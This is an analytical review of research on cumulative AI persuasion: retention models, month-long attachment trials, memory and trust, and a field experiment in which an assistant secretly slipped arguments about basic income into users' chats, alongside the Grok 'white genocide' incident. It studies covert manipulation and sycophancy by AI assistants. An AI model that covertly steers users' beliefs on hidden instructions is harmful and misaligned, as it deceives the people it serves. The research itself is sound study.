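The first chat produces a shift of d. By the second, r·d of it remains and the new chat adds another d. The total keeps growing until the amount lost between chats equals the amount each chat adds. At that point m = r·m + d, so the ceiling is:

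m = d/(1 − r)

The table shows the total shift for a dose of 0.1 SD a week:

| Weekly retention (r) | After 1 chat | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks | After a year | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

A one-session study would find the same 0.1 SD effect in all three cases. Eight weeks later, the person's opinion might have moved by 0.2 SD or by 0.67 SD, depending only on how much of each session's effect lasts.

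The 1.86 SD shift after a year is hard to believe, because it would put the average user beyond about 97% of people who never had the chats. Long before that, the AI would probably run out of new arguments, and most of the people who could be persuaded would already have been. So if retention is high, the effect each chat adds almost certainly shrinks at some point.

The dose could shrink through habituation, with each chat having less effect because the user has heard it all before. It could also shrink if users become suspicious, for example after noticing that the assistant keeps recommending the same company. The warnings tested by Orchinik and Rand cut persuasion by about half. Suspicion might lower r as well as d, because someone who decides that the assistant is trying to sell them something may also discount its earlier advice. Growing trust would have the opposite effect.

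Here are the totals after eight weekly chats, starting from a dose of 0.1 SD:

| Change in the dose | Total if r = 0.5 | Total if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Falls by 20% each week (habituation) | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Halves after the fourth chat (suspicion) | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Grows by 10% each week (trust) | 0.36 | 0.99 |

These rates are only illustrative. With habituation and high retention, the total peaks at about 0.33 SD around the ninth week and then declines, even though the chats continue. A researcher who stopped after two months would see the total rising and might wrongly expect it to keep rising.

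### Evidence from repeated conversations

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes what may be the largest public dataset of repeated AI conversations about a single topic. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults talked with an AI once a week for four weeks, which produced 3,080 conversations. Each person kept the same AI model and topic throughout, and the topic was either climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation. After each chat, participants reported how convinced they still were of their initial arguments, how much the chat had changed their opinion, and how much of an imaginary €100 they would keep rather than donate to a relevant charity.

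The paper describes the data but doesn't report how persuasion changed from week to week. Other researchers can analyse this, but it will be hard to estimate r and d because participants gave their opinions after each chat but not before it. Suppose someone has moved by 10 points after the first week and 15 after the second. The data would look the same whether the first effect lasted in full and the second chat added 5 points, or half of the first effect faded and the second chat added 10.

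The study also had no group without persuasive chats, so a change in the news could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. The AI's job was to point out fallacies in the participant's arguments rather than to argue for a fixed position, and on-screen prompts encouraged participants to challenge it. Of the 2,644 people who registered, only 814 completed all four weeks. If the people who found the AI irritating left early, the average effect among those who stayed could rise each week even if nobody became easier to persuade.

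*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) also tested whether trust wears down, but over about 45 minutes rather than weeks. The 205 participants saw 40 questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law, each with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated how much they trusted each answer from 1 to 7. Ten answers were correct. The other 30 were wrong, with explanations written to make them convincing.

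Average trust fell from 4.9 at the start to 4.5 near the end. The fitted trend fell by 0.005 points per question, or about 0.2 points over the whole session. A misleading explanation had almost no effect on trust in the next one, but longer runs did seem to affect trust. It fell from 4.1 after one detected error to nearly 2.0 after ten in a row, and rose above 5.8 after ten sound explanations in a row.

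The figures for runs are less informative than they look, because Fan and colleagues counted an error as detected whenever the participant gave it a trust rating of 1 to 3. People who rate nearly everything low will have long runs of "detections", and their next rating will probably be low too. The overall decline is also hard to interpret. Everyone saw mostly wrong answers, and no group saw only correct ones, so boredom could explain a drop of a few tenths of a point. General trust in AI barely changed overall, with about 10% of people moving from "somewhat trust" to neutral and about 11% moving the other way.

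The study provides some evidence that repeated misleading explanations erode trust, but the erosion was slight, even after 30 wrong answers in 45 minutes. Participants apparently weren't told which answers were wrong. In daily life, people sometimes find out, for example when a recommended product turns out to be useless, and suspicion might then grow faster than it did in this study. It might also never develop if the user can't check the advice.

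People seem to start with a lot of trust in an AI, and bad advice seems to lower that trust more easily than good advice raises it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people agreed with persuasive AIs 90% of the time when the AIs had been helpful, compared with 55% when their record was mixed. But the helpful AIs did not become detectably more persuasive between the first trial and the last. If this pattern holds over months, an AI's influence is more likely to shrink than to grow, unless users become attached to it. The pattern also suggests that a manipulative assistant would have to be useful most of the time to keep its influence.

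The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether effects build up. Its weekly estimates stayed flat, which could equally reflect low retention or a very small dose.

### What a single session can tell us about the model

A one-session study estimates d for a person's first conversation, but it can't estimate r, or d for later conversations. Adding one follow-up helps only partly, because it shows how much the effect has declined by then but not the shape of the decline, which also matters.

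The policy study shows why. Its AI kept about 14% of its effect after roughly 43 weeks. If the effect faded at a constant rate, weekly retention was 0.14^(1/43) = 0.955, and eight weekly doses of 0.1 SD would add up to about 0.69 SD. But perhaps 86% of the effect disappeared within the first week and the rest was permanent. Then the eight doses would leave eight permanent pieces of 0.014 SD, plus the temporary part of the latest dose:

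8 × 0.014 + 0.086 = 0.20 SD

The same follow-up result is therefore compatible with either a large or a small build-up. A second follow-up after a week or two would help distinguish the two, and would be much quicker than waiting another ten months.

To measure retention (r) and dose (d) separately, researchers would have to ask for people's opinions immediately before and after every chat, and compare them with a control group on the same schedule. The change during a chat gives d, and the share of the earlier shift that remains at the start of the next chat gives r. By the 16/d² rule, measuring a single dose of 0.1 SD takes about 1,600 people per group, but distinguishing a total of 0.20 SD from one of 0.67 SD after eight weeks takes only about 16/0.47² = 72. If as many people dropped out as in Talk2AI, researchers would have to recruit about 250 per group and still check whether the people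 who left differed from those who stayed.

The effect measured straight after a single political conversation with a chatbot could be about seven times the effect that remains ten months later. But if someone has the same kind of conversation every week, that measurement could easily understate the total effect. If each chat shifts opinion by the same amount, the total shift straight after a later chat is at least as large as the shift after the first, and larger if any of the earlier effect remains. None of these experiments shows opinions moving further week after week, so the case for a large build-up rests on this arithmetic and on evidence that the effects of a single exposure sometimes last.

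## Do relationship, trust and memory make an AI more influential?

Participants in one-session studies have no history with the AI they talk to, whereas many real users have talked to the same assistant for months and may have had its help with fixing a spreadsheet, getting over a break-up and choosing a school. If that history makes people easier to persuade, one-session studies understate the risk. But users may also have learned that the assistant makes things up, in which case the studies overstate it.

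### What a first meeting lacks

Messages are more persuasive when the source seems expert, likeable and trustworthy, according to decades of research reviewed in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* People can judge a familiar chatbot by its track record, but an unfamiliar one only by the general reputation of AI.

A familiar assistant may also have stored details about the user, such as their job, interests and worries. Much of this comes from disclosure, the sharing of personal information, which also tends to bring people closer. Some users become attached, feeling a bond with the AI and missing it when it is gone. Others depend on it without being attached. For example, someone who uses an assistant for every work email has a reason to keep using it, and may have stopped asking colleagues for advice.

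In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, says that influence "accumulates with time" and that an AI might use rapport to persuade people more effectively. Both ideas are plausible, but the talk's evidence on relationships is about attachment and wellbeing, and its evidence on persuasion comes from other experiments.

A relationship with an AI could make people more attached to it, make them trust it more, or give it more power to change their beliefs or choices. These are separate effects, and none guarantees the others. For example, many people love a relative but ignore that relative's political opinions.

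### Attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest relevant trial, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The participants, 2,028 British adults recruited through Prolific, chatted with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

All the chatbots ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers made five versions that differed in friendliness, using a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes a model's internal calculations towards or away from a behaviour. The warmest version joked, expressed feelings and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. The researchers also randomly decided whether each person discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered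 earlier conversations.

The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month on scales from 0 to 100:

| Participants' rating | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Stable |
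| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell by 1.7 a week on average |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose by 1.9 a week on average |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | No significant change |

Over time, people liked the friendly chatbots less and the cold ones more. Yet they became sadder about the chats ending, especially with the friendly versions. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", which also happens in addiction.

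The evidence that attachment kept growing is weaker than the evidence for a difference between the versions. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. That prospect may have made them sadder that the chats were over, even if their attachment had formed weeks earlier and was no longer growing.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them say goodbye to their AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44% did it. These people had reported much more sadness about the chats ending than those who left (65.6 compared with 35.9). In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one session with the AI, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies a rate of roughly 28%. The researchers did not randomly assign people to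 one session or a month of contact, so the longer contact may not explain the whole difference.

Goodbyes were most common with a moderately friendly chatbot, but they were also fairly common with the coldest one. Overall, goodbye rates did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions. Some people probably said goodbye just out of politeness or curiosity. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

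In the trial, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The results imply one extra person with this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if they also discuss personal matters rather than politics. The main analysis counted even tiny rises and falls, so some of these people may have barely changed. The chatbot's friendliness had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

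These chatbots were not unusually friendly by commercial standards. Attachment peaked at half the maximum dose of the steering vector. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from various developers and found that the typical 2025 release was about as friendly as their chatbot at just over a quarter of the maximum dose.

A second four-week trial, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, found no such effect of design. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. The paper's revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on any of these. (Some later work, including *The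 User-In-Context Framework* (2026), still describes the trial as showing that these conditions influenced dependence.)

With about 327 people for each way of talking, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 SD or more, so it could have missed a small one. It also tested a less direct cause of attachment, because a chatbot with an engaging voice may still make no attempt to befriend the user.

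Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, and those who trusted it more were more emotionally dependent on it. But the study did not randomise trust or time spent, so loneliness could have caused heavy use, and dependence could have caused trust.

### Trust

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) looked at how opinions of a chatbot change over several days. This Google DeepMind study is separate from Akbulut's earlier work on manipulation. 992 people talked to a chatbot about their personal relationships for 15–20 minutes a day over five days, on topics such as setting boundaries and showing affection. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions, another's had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire.

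People rated the chatbot as more competent, more useful and closer to them as the days went by. Closeness ratings averaged 4.2 and rose by about 0.6 points between the first day and the last. They rose about as fast in the group whose chatbot had no memory, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than memory.

The topic changed every day, though, and there was no group without a chatbot, so some of the rise could have come from the topics. In the British trial, helpfulness ratings stayed flat over 20 sessions. The studies used different chatbots and tasks, but confidence in an AI may rise for a few days and then level off.

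Participants' reported willingness to take the chatbot's advice also rose during the study. Both personalised groups began about 0.35–0.4 SD below the control group on this measure. The likely cause is that their chatbots were instructed to personalise replies and the control group's was not. Memory can't explain the gap, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day.

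By the end of the week, participants in the control group were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Their comfort with asking people had fallen during the study, as had the memory group's. If this happens in daily life, an AI could gain influence even without gaining trust, because users would consult fewer people who might contradict it. This is an inference, since the researchers measured how participants felt about asking for advice, not whom they asked.

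### Beliefs and choices

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* comes closest to testing whether earned trust makes an AI more persuasive. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four chats, the AI argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, and students learned the correct answer after each chat. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer.

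In the last chat, the AI persuaded 95% of students if it had always been right before, 80% if its record was mixed, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Among the 24 students whose previously reliable AI now argued for a false answer, 96% accepted that answer. The sample is small, but this is the situation people worry about with a trusted assistant.

The AI's record affected how persuasive it was only when people learned the right answers. In the paper's overall figures, helpful AIs persuaded people 67% of the time when people got this feedback, and unhelpful ones 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the two kinds of AI were equally persuasive.

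Long-term use should therefore protect people more when they discover mistakes quickly, as in programming, than when the advice is about a marriage or a pension.

People can also notice an AI's errors without recognizing manipulation. In the first experiment, students whose AI was always wrong in the first four chats rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7).

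These chats lasted just over a minute on average, so the experiments test the effect of a short track record rather than a relationship. As far as track record goes, the results suggest that one-session studies get the AI's influence about right for users who have never caught it in an error, because people trust it from the start. The studies probably overstate its influence on users who have caught it in one.

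People worry about memory largely because an AI that knows someone well could choose the arguments most likely to work on them. One-session studies give this only limited support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a UK AI Security Institute project with over 76,000 participants and 19 models, tailoring arguments to the person had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy.

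*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reviews the conflicting evidence on personalisation. In one debate experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans when it had personal information about its opponents. In a separate series, three experiments suggested that personalisation was the most effective strategy, but they had no unpersonalised control group. A fourth experiment added one and found no significant difference.

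Their own experiment even found that personalisation can make an AI less persuasive. The 407 participants read about a fictional city's flood barrier and the budget experts recommended for its risks. A GPT-5.4 assistant then argued against the experts. It was most persuasive when its tone was neutral and it did not mention the participant's background. Tailoring the explanation to the participant's job, studies or hobbies made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis. When it did both, it was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored version.

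People who trusted the assistant more were also more persuaded, but neither tailoring nor warmth worked by raising trust. The tailoring was rather clumsy, since the assistant announced that it would explain things "based on your background in" whatever the participant had entered. Hobbies are also much less useful to a manipulator than months of conversation about a person's debts and fears.

The longer trials test memory better, and their results are also mostly null. In the British trial, participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory 83.6 out of 100 with the feature and 33.0 without. But memory had no detectable effect on how much they liked the chatbot or on their health, and it made them only slightly more likely to see it as a friend. In the five-day study, participants whom the AI remembered did not accept more of its impossible suggestions. They accepted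 slightly more of its plausible ones (0.17 SD), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could easily be chance.

The researchers reported no results from either trial on what happens when an AI uses its memory to persuade someone. Their results show that remembering a person doesn't automatically create closeness, but an AI instructed to exploit what it remembers could still be much more persuasive.

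The British trial did find one change in belief. People who had spent the month with relationship-seeking chatbots were more inclined to think that AI really is conscious, by 4.9 points out of 100. A single meeting had no detectable effect, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the change requires repeated interactions. But they questioned the single-meeting group a month after its only chat and the other group on its last day of chatting, so the effect of a single meeting could have faded. The finding also may not extend to other subjects, because a chatbot that talks about its feelings gives people direct, if misleading, evidence about whether AI has feelings.

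Better evidence may already exist. In weekly tasks, participants in the British trial also discussed moral dilemmas with the AI, and whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left the results for a separate paper, which should show whether friendlier chatbots changed more minds and raised more money, and whether any advantage grew over the month.

Those results may not isolate the effect of the relationship. In tests, the steering vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 36.9% to 88.6% across a slightly wider range of steering strengths than the trial used. A friendly chatbot might persuade people because they have grown attached to it, or because it flatters them during that day's conversation. A one-session study could detect the effect of flattery, but not the effect of an attachment built up over weeks.

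Direct testing has shown that a relationship-seeking design increases attachment. There is some evidence that familiarity raises trust, at least for a few days. It is still an inference that attachment makes people easier to persuade. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues found little effect on political views, so it gives no sign that familiarity alone makes people easy to persuade. However, its assistant was not designed to form a bond.

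### Building a relationship, then testing it

Researchers could test this inference by having some participants build a relationship with an AI, then randomising whether the AI tries to persuade each participant. Half the participants would use a friendly assistant with memory for four weeks. This should be long enough, since *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that people form a relationship with an AI after about a week of regular contact. The other half would play word games, the comparison activity in that study, and meet the assistant only at the end.

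In the last week, a random half of each group would have a conversation in which the assistant argues for a policy, and the rest would discuss something neutral. The assistant would have the same instructions and tone in both groups, so that only the history differed. The result of interest is:

extra influence from the relationship = effect of the persuasive chat on long-term users − effect of the persuasive chat on new users

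This needs a large sample, because each of the two effects has its own chance error. The rule of 16/d² people per group becomes 32/d² in each of the four groups, where d is now the difference between the two effects. If the chat moves new users by 0.2 SD and long-term users by 0.3 SD, d is 0.1 and the study needs about 12,800 people. If the relationship doubles the effect to 0.4 SD, d is 0.2 and about 3,200 people are enough.

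In the British trial, 1,820 people reached the final session. A study of that size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.27 SD or more, so a relationship could double the effect of a typical persuasive chat without the researchers noticing. If researchers asked for people's opinions beforehand, and those answers explained three-quarters of the variation in the later ones, they would need only a quarter as many participants to detect the same difference.

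Additional experimental groups could show which part of the relationship matters. One group of long-term users could hear the arguments from their usual assistant with its memory erased, and another from an unfamiliar assistant with access to everything they had told their usual one. If the usual assistant were still more persuasive than a new one without its memory, the cause would be trust or attachment rather than stored knowledge. If the unfamiliar assistant with access to the memory were more persuasive than the usual one without it, developers and regulators should worry more about who can read the stored memory.

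Deceiving people who have become attached to a chatbot could hurt them more than deceiving people who have just started using it. Researchers could reduce this risk by using honest arguments about policies that reasonable people disagree about, or by asking participants to divide a small bonus between two good charities. They would still have to tell participants afterwards that the assistant had been trying to persuade them, and some might be upset.

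The experiment would also miss people who seek out an AI companion on their own, because researchers would assign the relationship. About a third of participants in the British trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, and 4% did so daily. Daily users may form much stronger bonds than people paid to chat for ten minutes a day.

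## How often do persuasive conversations happen in ordinary use?

An assistant can't change someone's mind about a subject that never comes up, even if that person has trusted it for months. In a one-session study the subject always comes up, because researchers pay people to discuss it. If exposure (whether and how often a person receives the persuasive message) is rare in daily life, one-session studies overstate the risk, however well they measure what happens during the conversation.

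In the simplest case:

effect on all users = share of users exposed × effect on those exposed

If a chatbot moves people by 10 points in a study, but only 5% of its users ever have a conversation like the one in the study, the average user moves by half a point.

### An old problem in persuasion research

In a 1959 paper, *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, the psychologist Carl Hovland discussed why experiments often found that a message changed many people's attitudes, while surveys of the public found that real campaigns changed few. One of his explanations was that an experiment has a captive audience. Outside experiments, people choose what to read and watch, and they tend to choose things they already agree with.

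In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller split persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. People who follow politics closely receive the most messages, but they also have firm views and reject more of what they hear. People who ignore politics might be easier to persuade, but the messages seldom reach them. The formula therefore has to use the effect on the people who would actually be exposed, which may be smaller than the average in a paid sample.

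Field experiments test persuasion on people going about their normal lives. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 of them, and its best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate was zero. Lack of exposure can't be the only reason, because in many of these experiments campaigners spoke to voters at the door or by phone. Most voters in a general election also know which party they prefer and hear from both sides.

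### The cost of starting a conversation

Much of the evidence on AI and elections concerns only the second step, whether a conversation persuades people once it happens. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which chatbots argued for election candidates in the US, Canada and Poland. The effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. In the US presidential experiment, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the AI (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, PsyPost reports. But the researchers had assigned everyone to a conversation, and participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. It is unclear whether the effects would carry over to real politics (Nature Asia, 2025).

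In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for what it would cost a campaign to get voters talking to a chatbot. They began with two survey experiments involving 10,417 people. In the first, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. It moved opinions by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case moved them by 0.35. After five weeks, both effects had fallen to about 0.2. In the second experiment, which covered three policies, real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds did at least as well as the chatbot.

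The researchers then bought adverts on Meta's social networks inviting people to chat with the AI. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations. A second advert, which offered a $1 reward, produced 102 conversations for $264.35, including the rewards. For comparison, a YouTube advert that viewers can't skip costs about 5 cents per view during an election.

To turn these prices into a cost per vote, Chen and colleagues took the 5-point effect that remained after about a month in the first experiment. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used the 1% for adverts and assumed that chatbots would keep their whole effect. The last column below instead applies the median answer to both:

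| Method | Cost per contact | Cost per vote, as published | Cost per vote if both keep 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | $100 | $7 |
| Chatbot, ordinary Meta advert | $3.68 | $74 | $526 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 | $377 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 |

The published comparison deliberately favours the chatbot, yet it puts the chatbot's cost per vote at only about half to three-quarters of the advert's. With equal discounts, the chatbot costs about 50 times as much or more. The actual ratio depends on how much attention each gets. Someone who answers a chatbot is at least reading, while someone waiting for a YouTube video to start may not be watching the advert.

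Few people start these conversations, which also limits their overall effect. Of the 8,253 people who saw the second Meta advert, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. A 5-point effect on those who talk is therefore an average effect of about 0.04 points on everyone who sees the advert. Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones in these experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, once a conversation starts, but that wouldn't by itself make more people click on the advert.

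### Eight weeks with a secretly biased assistant

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't have to pay for conversations with its users, but it does have to bring up the subject it wants to persuade them about. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, such as baseball and sinus treatments. The New York Times soon reported on it.

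Velez and colleagues tested a subtler method, stealth persuasion, in which an AI slips arguments into conversations about other things. In the summer of 2026 they emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a new AI platform. It worked much like ChatGPT, with web search, a voice mode and a choice between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. People could import a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. Fewer than one in 1,000 invitees enrolled.

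For the first four weeks, the assistant had no instructions about universal basic income, and participants got used to it through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, the 1,422 people in the stealth group had an assistant that argued against their own view of basic income. The other two groups kept the ordinary assistant. The researchers assigned the 632 people in one of these groups to talk, during the final survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Of the 632, 514 answered that survey.

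The model had a secret instruction to look out for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare. It could then add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, it was not to mention basic income. All participants earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income at least once. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics news story and some suggested topics to every group's platform, and by the end 60% of the stealth group had encountered it.

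The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the stealth group's 92,308 conversations, an average of 65 conversations per person. If the mentions had been spread evenly, they would have reached 89% of the group (1 − 0.966^65). The actual share was lower because some people gave the AI many opportunities to bring up basic income and others gave it none.

The results of the two methods were very different:

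| | Eight weeks of stealth | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on attitudes to basic income (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 SD (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 SD (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect on support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Median words about basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in feeling that the AI was trying to persuade | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |
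| Increase in feeling that the AI was biased | 0.12 SD | 1.28 SD |

The stealth effect is statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test and borderline on the more usual two-sided test. The weekly surveys, which used one question instead of three, gave estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD, with no sign of growth. Any build-up of the kind described in "Do the effects fade, last or build up with repeated exposure?" was too small for this study to detect.

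### Rare messages or weak ones?

It is tempting to put the tenfold gap down to rarity, since so many people never got the message. The arithmetic suggests otherwise. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of hearing the AI argue its assigned side at least once by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did after the overt conversation, the average effect would have been:

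0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD

The actual effect was less than a fifth of what rarity alone would predict. Dividing it by the extra exposure gives the effect on the people the message reached, 0.034/0.51 = 0.067 SD. (The paper gives 0.068, from unrounded figures.) So rarity accounts for a factor of about 2 in the gap, and weaker persuasion of the people reached accounts for about 5. Rarity would not explain the whole gap even if demand effects had inflated the measured effect of the overt chat. If the real effect was only 0.23 SD, the lower estimate from the money games, rarity alone would still predict 0.12 SD.

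Brevity is one likely reason the effect was weak. If persuasion were proportional to the number of words, a stealth conversation would have an effect of 0.36 × 54/212 = 0.09 SD. But people who heard the AI argue its side heard it in an average of 2.7 conversations, which would add up to about 0.25 SD if none of the effect faded. Some of it probably did fade, since many of these messages came weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the AI an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. This estimate is only suggestive, because the researchers did the analysis after seeing the results and because people's choice of topics determined who was in this group.

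A pilot on the same platform gives better evidence of what a hidden instruction can do. During the four weeks of preparation, the researchers paid users to discuss social media with the assistant. For a random half, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health, and for the other half it gave a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, five times the stealth effect on basic income. The effect fell to 0.10 SD after three weeks, and to an undetectable 0.03 SD after nine. The topic was different and the researchers had not preregistered the analysis, but the AI's aim was just as hidden as in the main experiment. The main differences were that users raised the subject themselves, because they were paid to, and that the AI could then argue at length.

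Velez and colleagues also tested whether people who heard more persuasion moved more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion they would provide. The top third went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but the top third moved no further. The study was too small to rule out a stronger effect among people who heard more. If every conversation had added the same amount, the top third should have moved about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, and the chance error in comparing thirds of this sample is roughly 0.04 SD.

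### The price of being noticed

Users might notice if a company pushed harder. Even the restrained instruction made people slightly more likely to feel that the assistant was biased, and it reduced their willingness to recommend the assistant and to keep using it by 0.11 SD each. In a separate test, the researchers generated overt replies to real user messages, and a model trained on human preferences scored them 0.41 SD lower than the stealth replies.

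It is uncertain how much this would deter a company. The differences in willingness are barely statistically significant, and the stealth group did not trust the assistant less or send detectably fewer messages, though participants were being paid to keep chatting. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that people who already think an AI is politically biased are harder to persuade, so a slant that became public would probably hurt the company much more.

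### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots persuade people in ordinary use, because a chatbot can't force its users into an overtly persuasive conversation. The evidence is good for the case they tested, since they used the same people, issue and questions for both methods. The survey-style conversation had about ten times the effect. Chen's experts, who were judging YouTube adverts, guessed that 14% of a survey effect would carry over to real life. In Velez and colleagues' study, the figure was about 9%.

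The discount could easily differ for another issue or company. Several features of the experiment probably made stealth persuasion easier than usual. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, and the subject fits into any conversation about work or money. The researchers also paid people to have ten conversations a week and steered them towards economics. An AI would have had far fewer chances to bring up abortion, and people would have been harder to persuade.

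Other features also limited the AI's persuasiveness. Its instruction limited it to a sentence or two, and it had no special training in persuasion, which can make models considerably more persuasive. The researchers didn't slant the sources it found in web searches. Participants had known the assistant for only about a month, and they knew they were in a study. The consent form had also warned them that they might encounter persuasive information, a milder version of the warnings Orchinik and Rand tested.

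A determined company could also tilt every answer about public affairs slightly to the left or right, rather than promote one policy. It would have many more chances to persuade users, but outsiders would also have many more answers to compare. Velez and colleagues argue that independent audits could detect such a slant.

The experiment is also less reassuring about elections than the comparison with 0.36 SD suggests. It estimated an effect of 1 percentage point on support for a monthly payment, but the confidence interval goes up to 3.7. That rules out an effect close to the 21 points from the overt conversation, but not a shift large enough to decide a close election.

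### How often people bring up politics

Persuasion need not be covert when users raise politics themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In 0.01%, users asked whom or what to vote for.

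The last figure amounts to about 25 conversations. Claude identified them by reading a sample of conversations and answering fixed questions about each one, according to Anthropic. Because such conversations are so rare, a few mistakes could change the estimate a lot. The estimate also depends on the definition. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data from April and May in the newsletter Free Systems, counted only conversations mainly about politics and got about half a percent. That put politics 66th out of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. Only 3% of those conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

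These are shares of conversations, and the share of people who have at least one such conversation is larger. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 80 in eight weeks. If 0.51% of all conversations concern elections and these are spread evenly across users, about a third of people with that level of use will have at least one in that time (1 − 0.9949^80 = 34%). The true share is lower because the same people ask about politics repeatedly. They probably also have the firmest opinions, as Zaller would predict.

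Politics takes up a larger share of conversations as people get ready to vote. In states with May primaries, the share was about 20% higher than it otherwise would have been, according to the Free Systems analysis. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day in November, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, with the latter about ten times the September share. In the weeks before the 2024 election, the election share across all the company's products was just over 1%, according to a summary of Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024*. Many people use Claude for work, so its users may not be typical, and the shares for other chatbots could be higher or lower.
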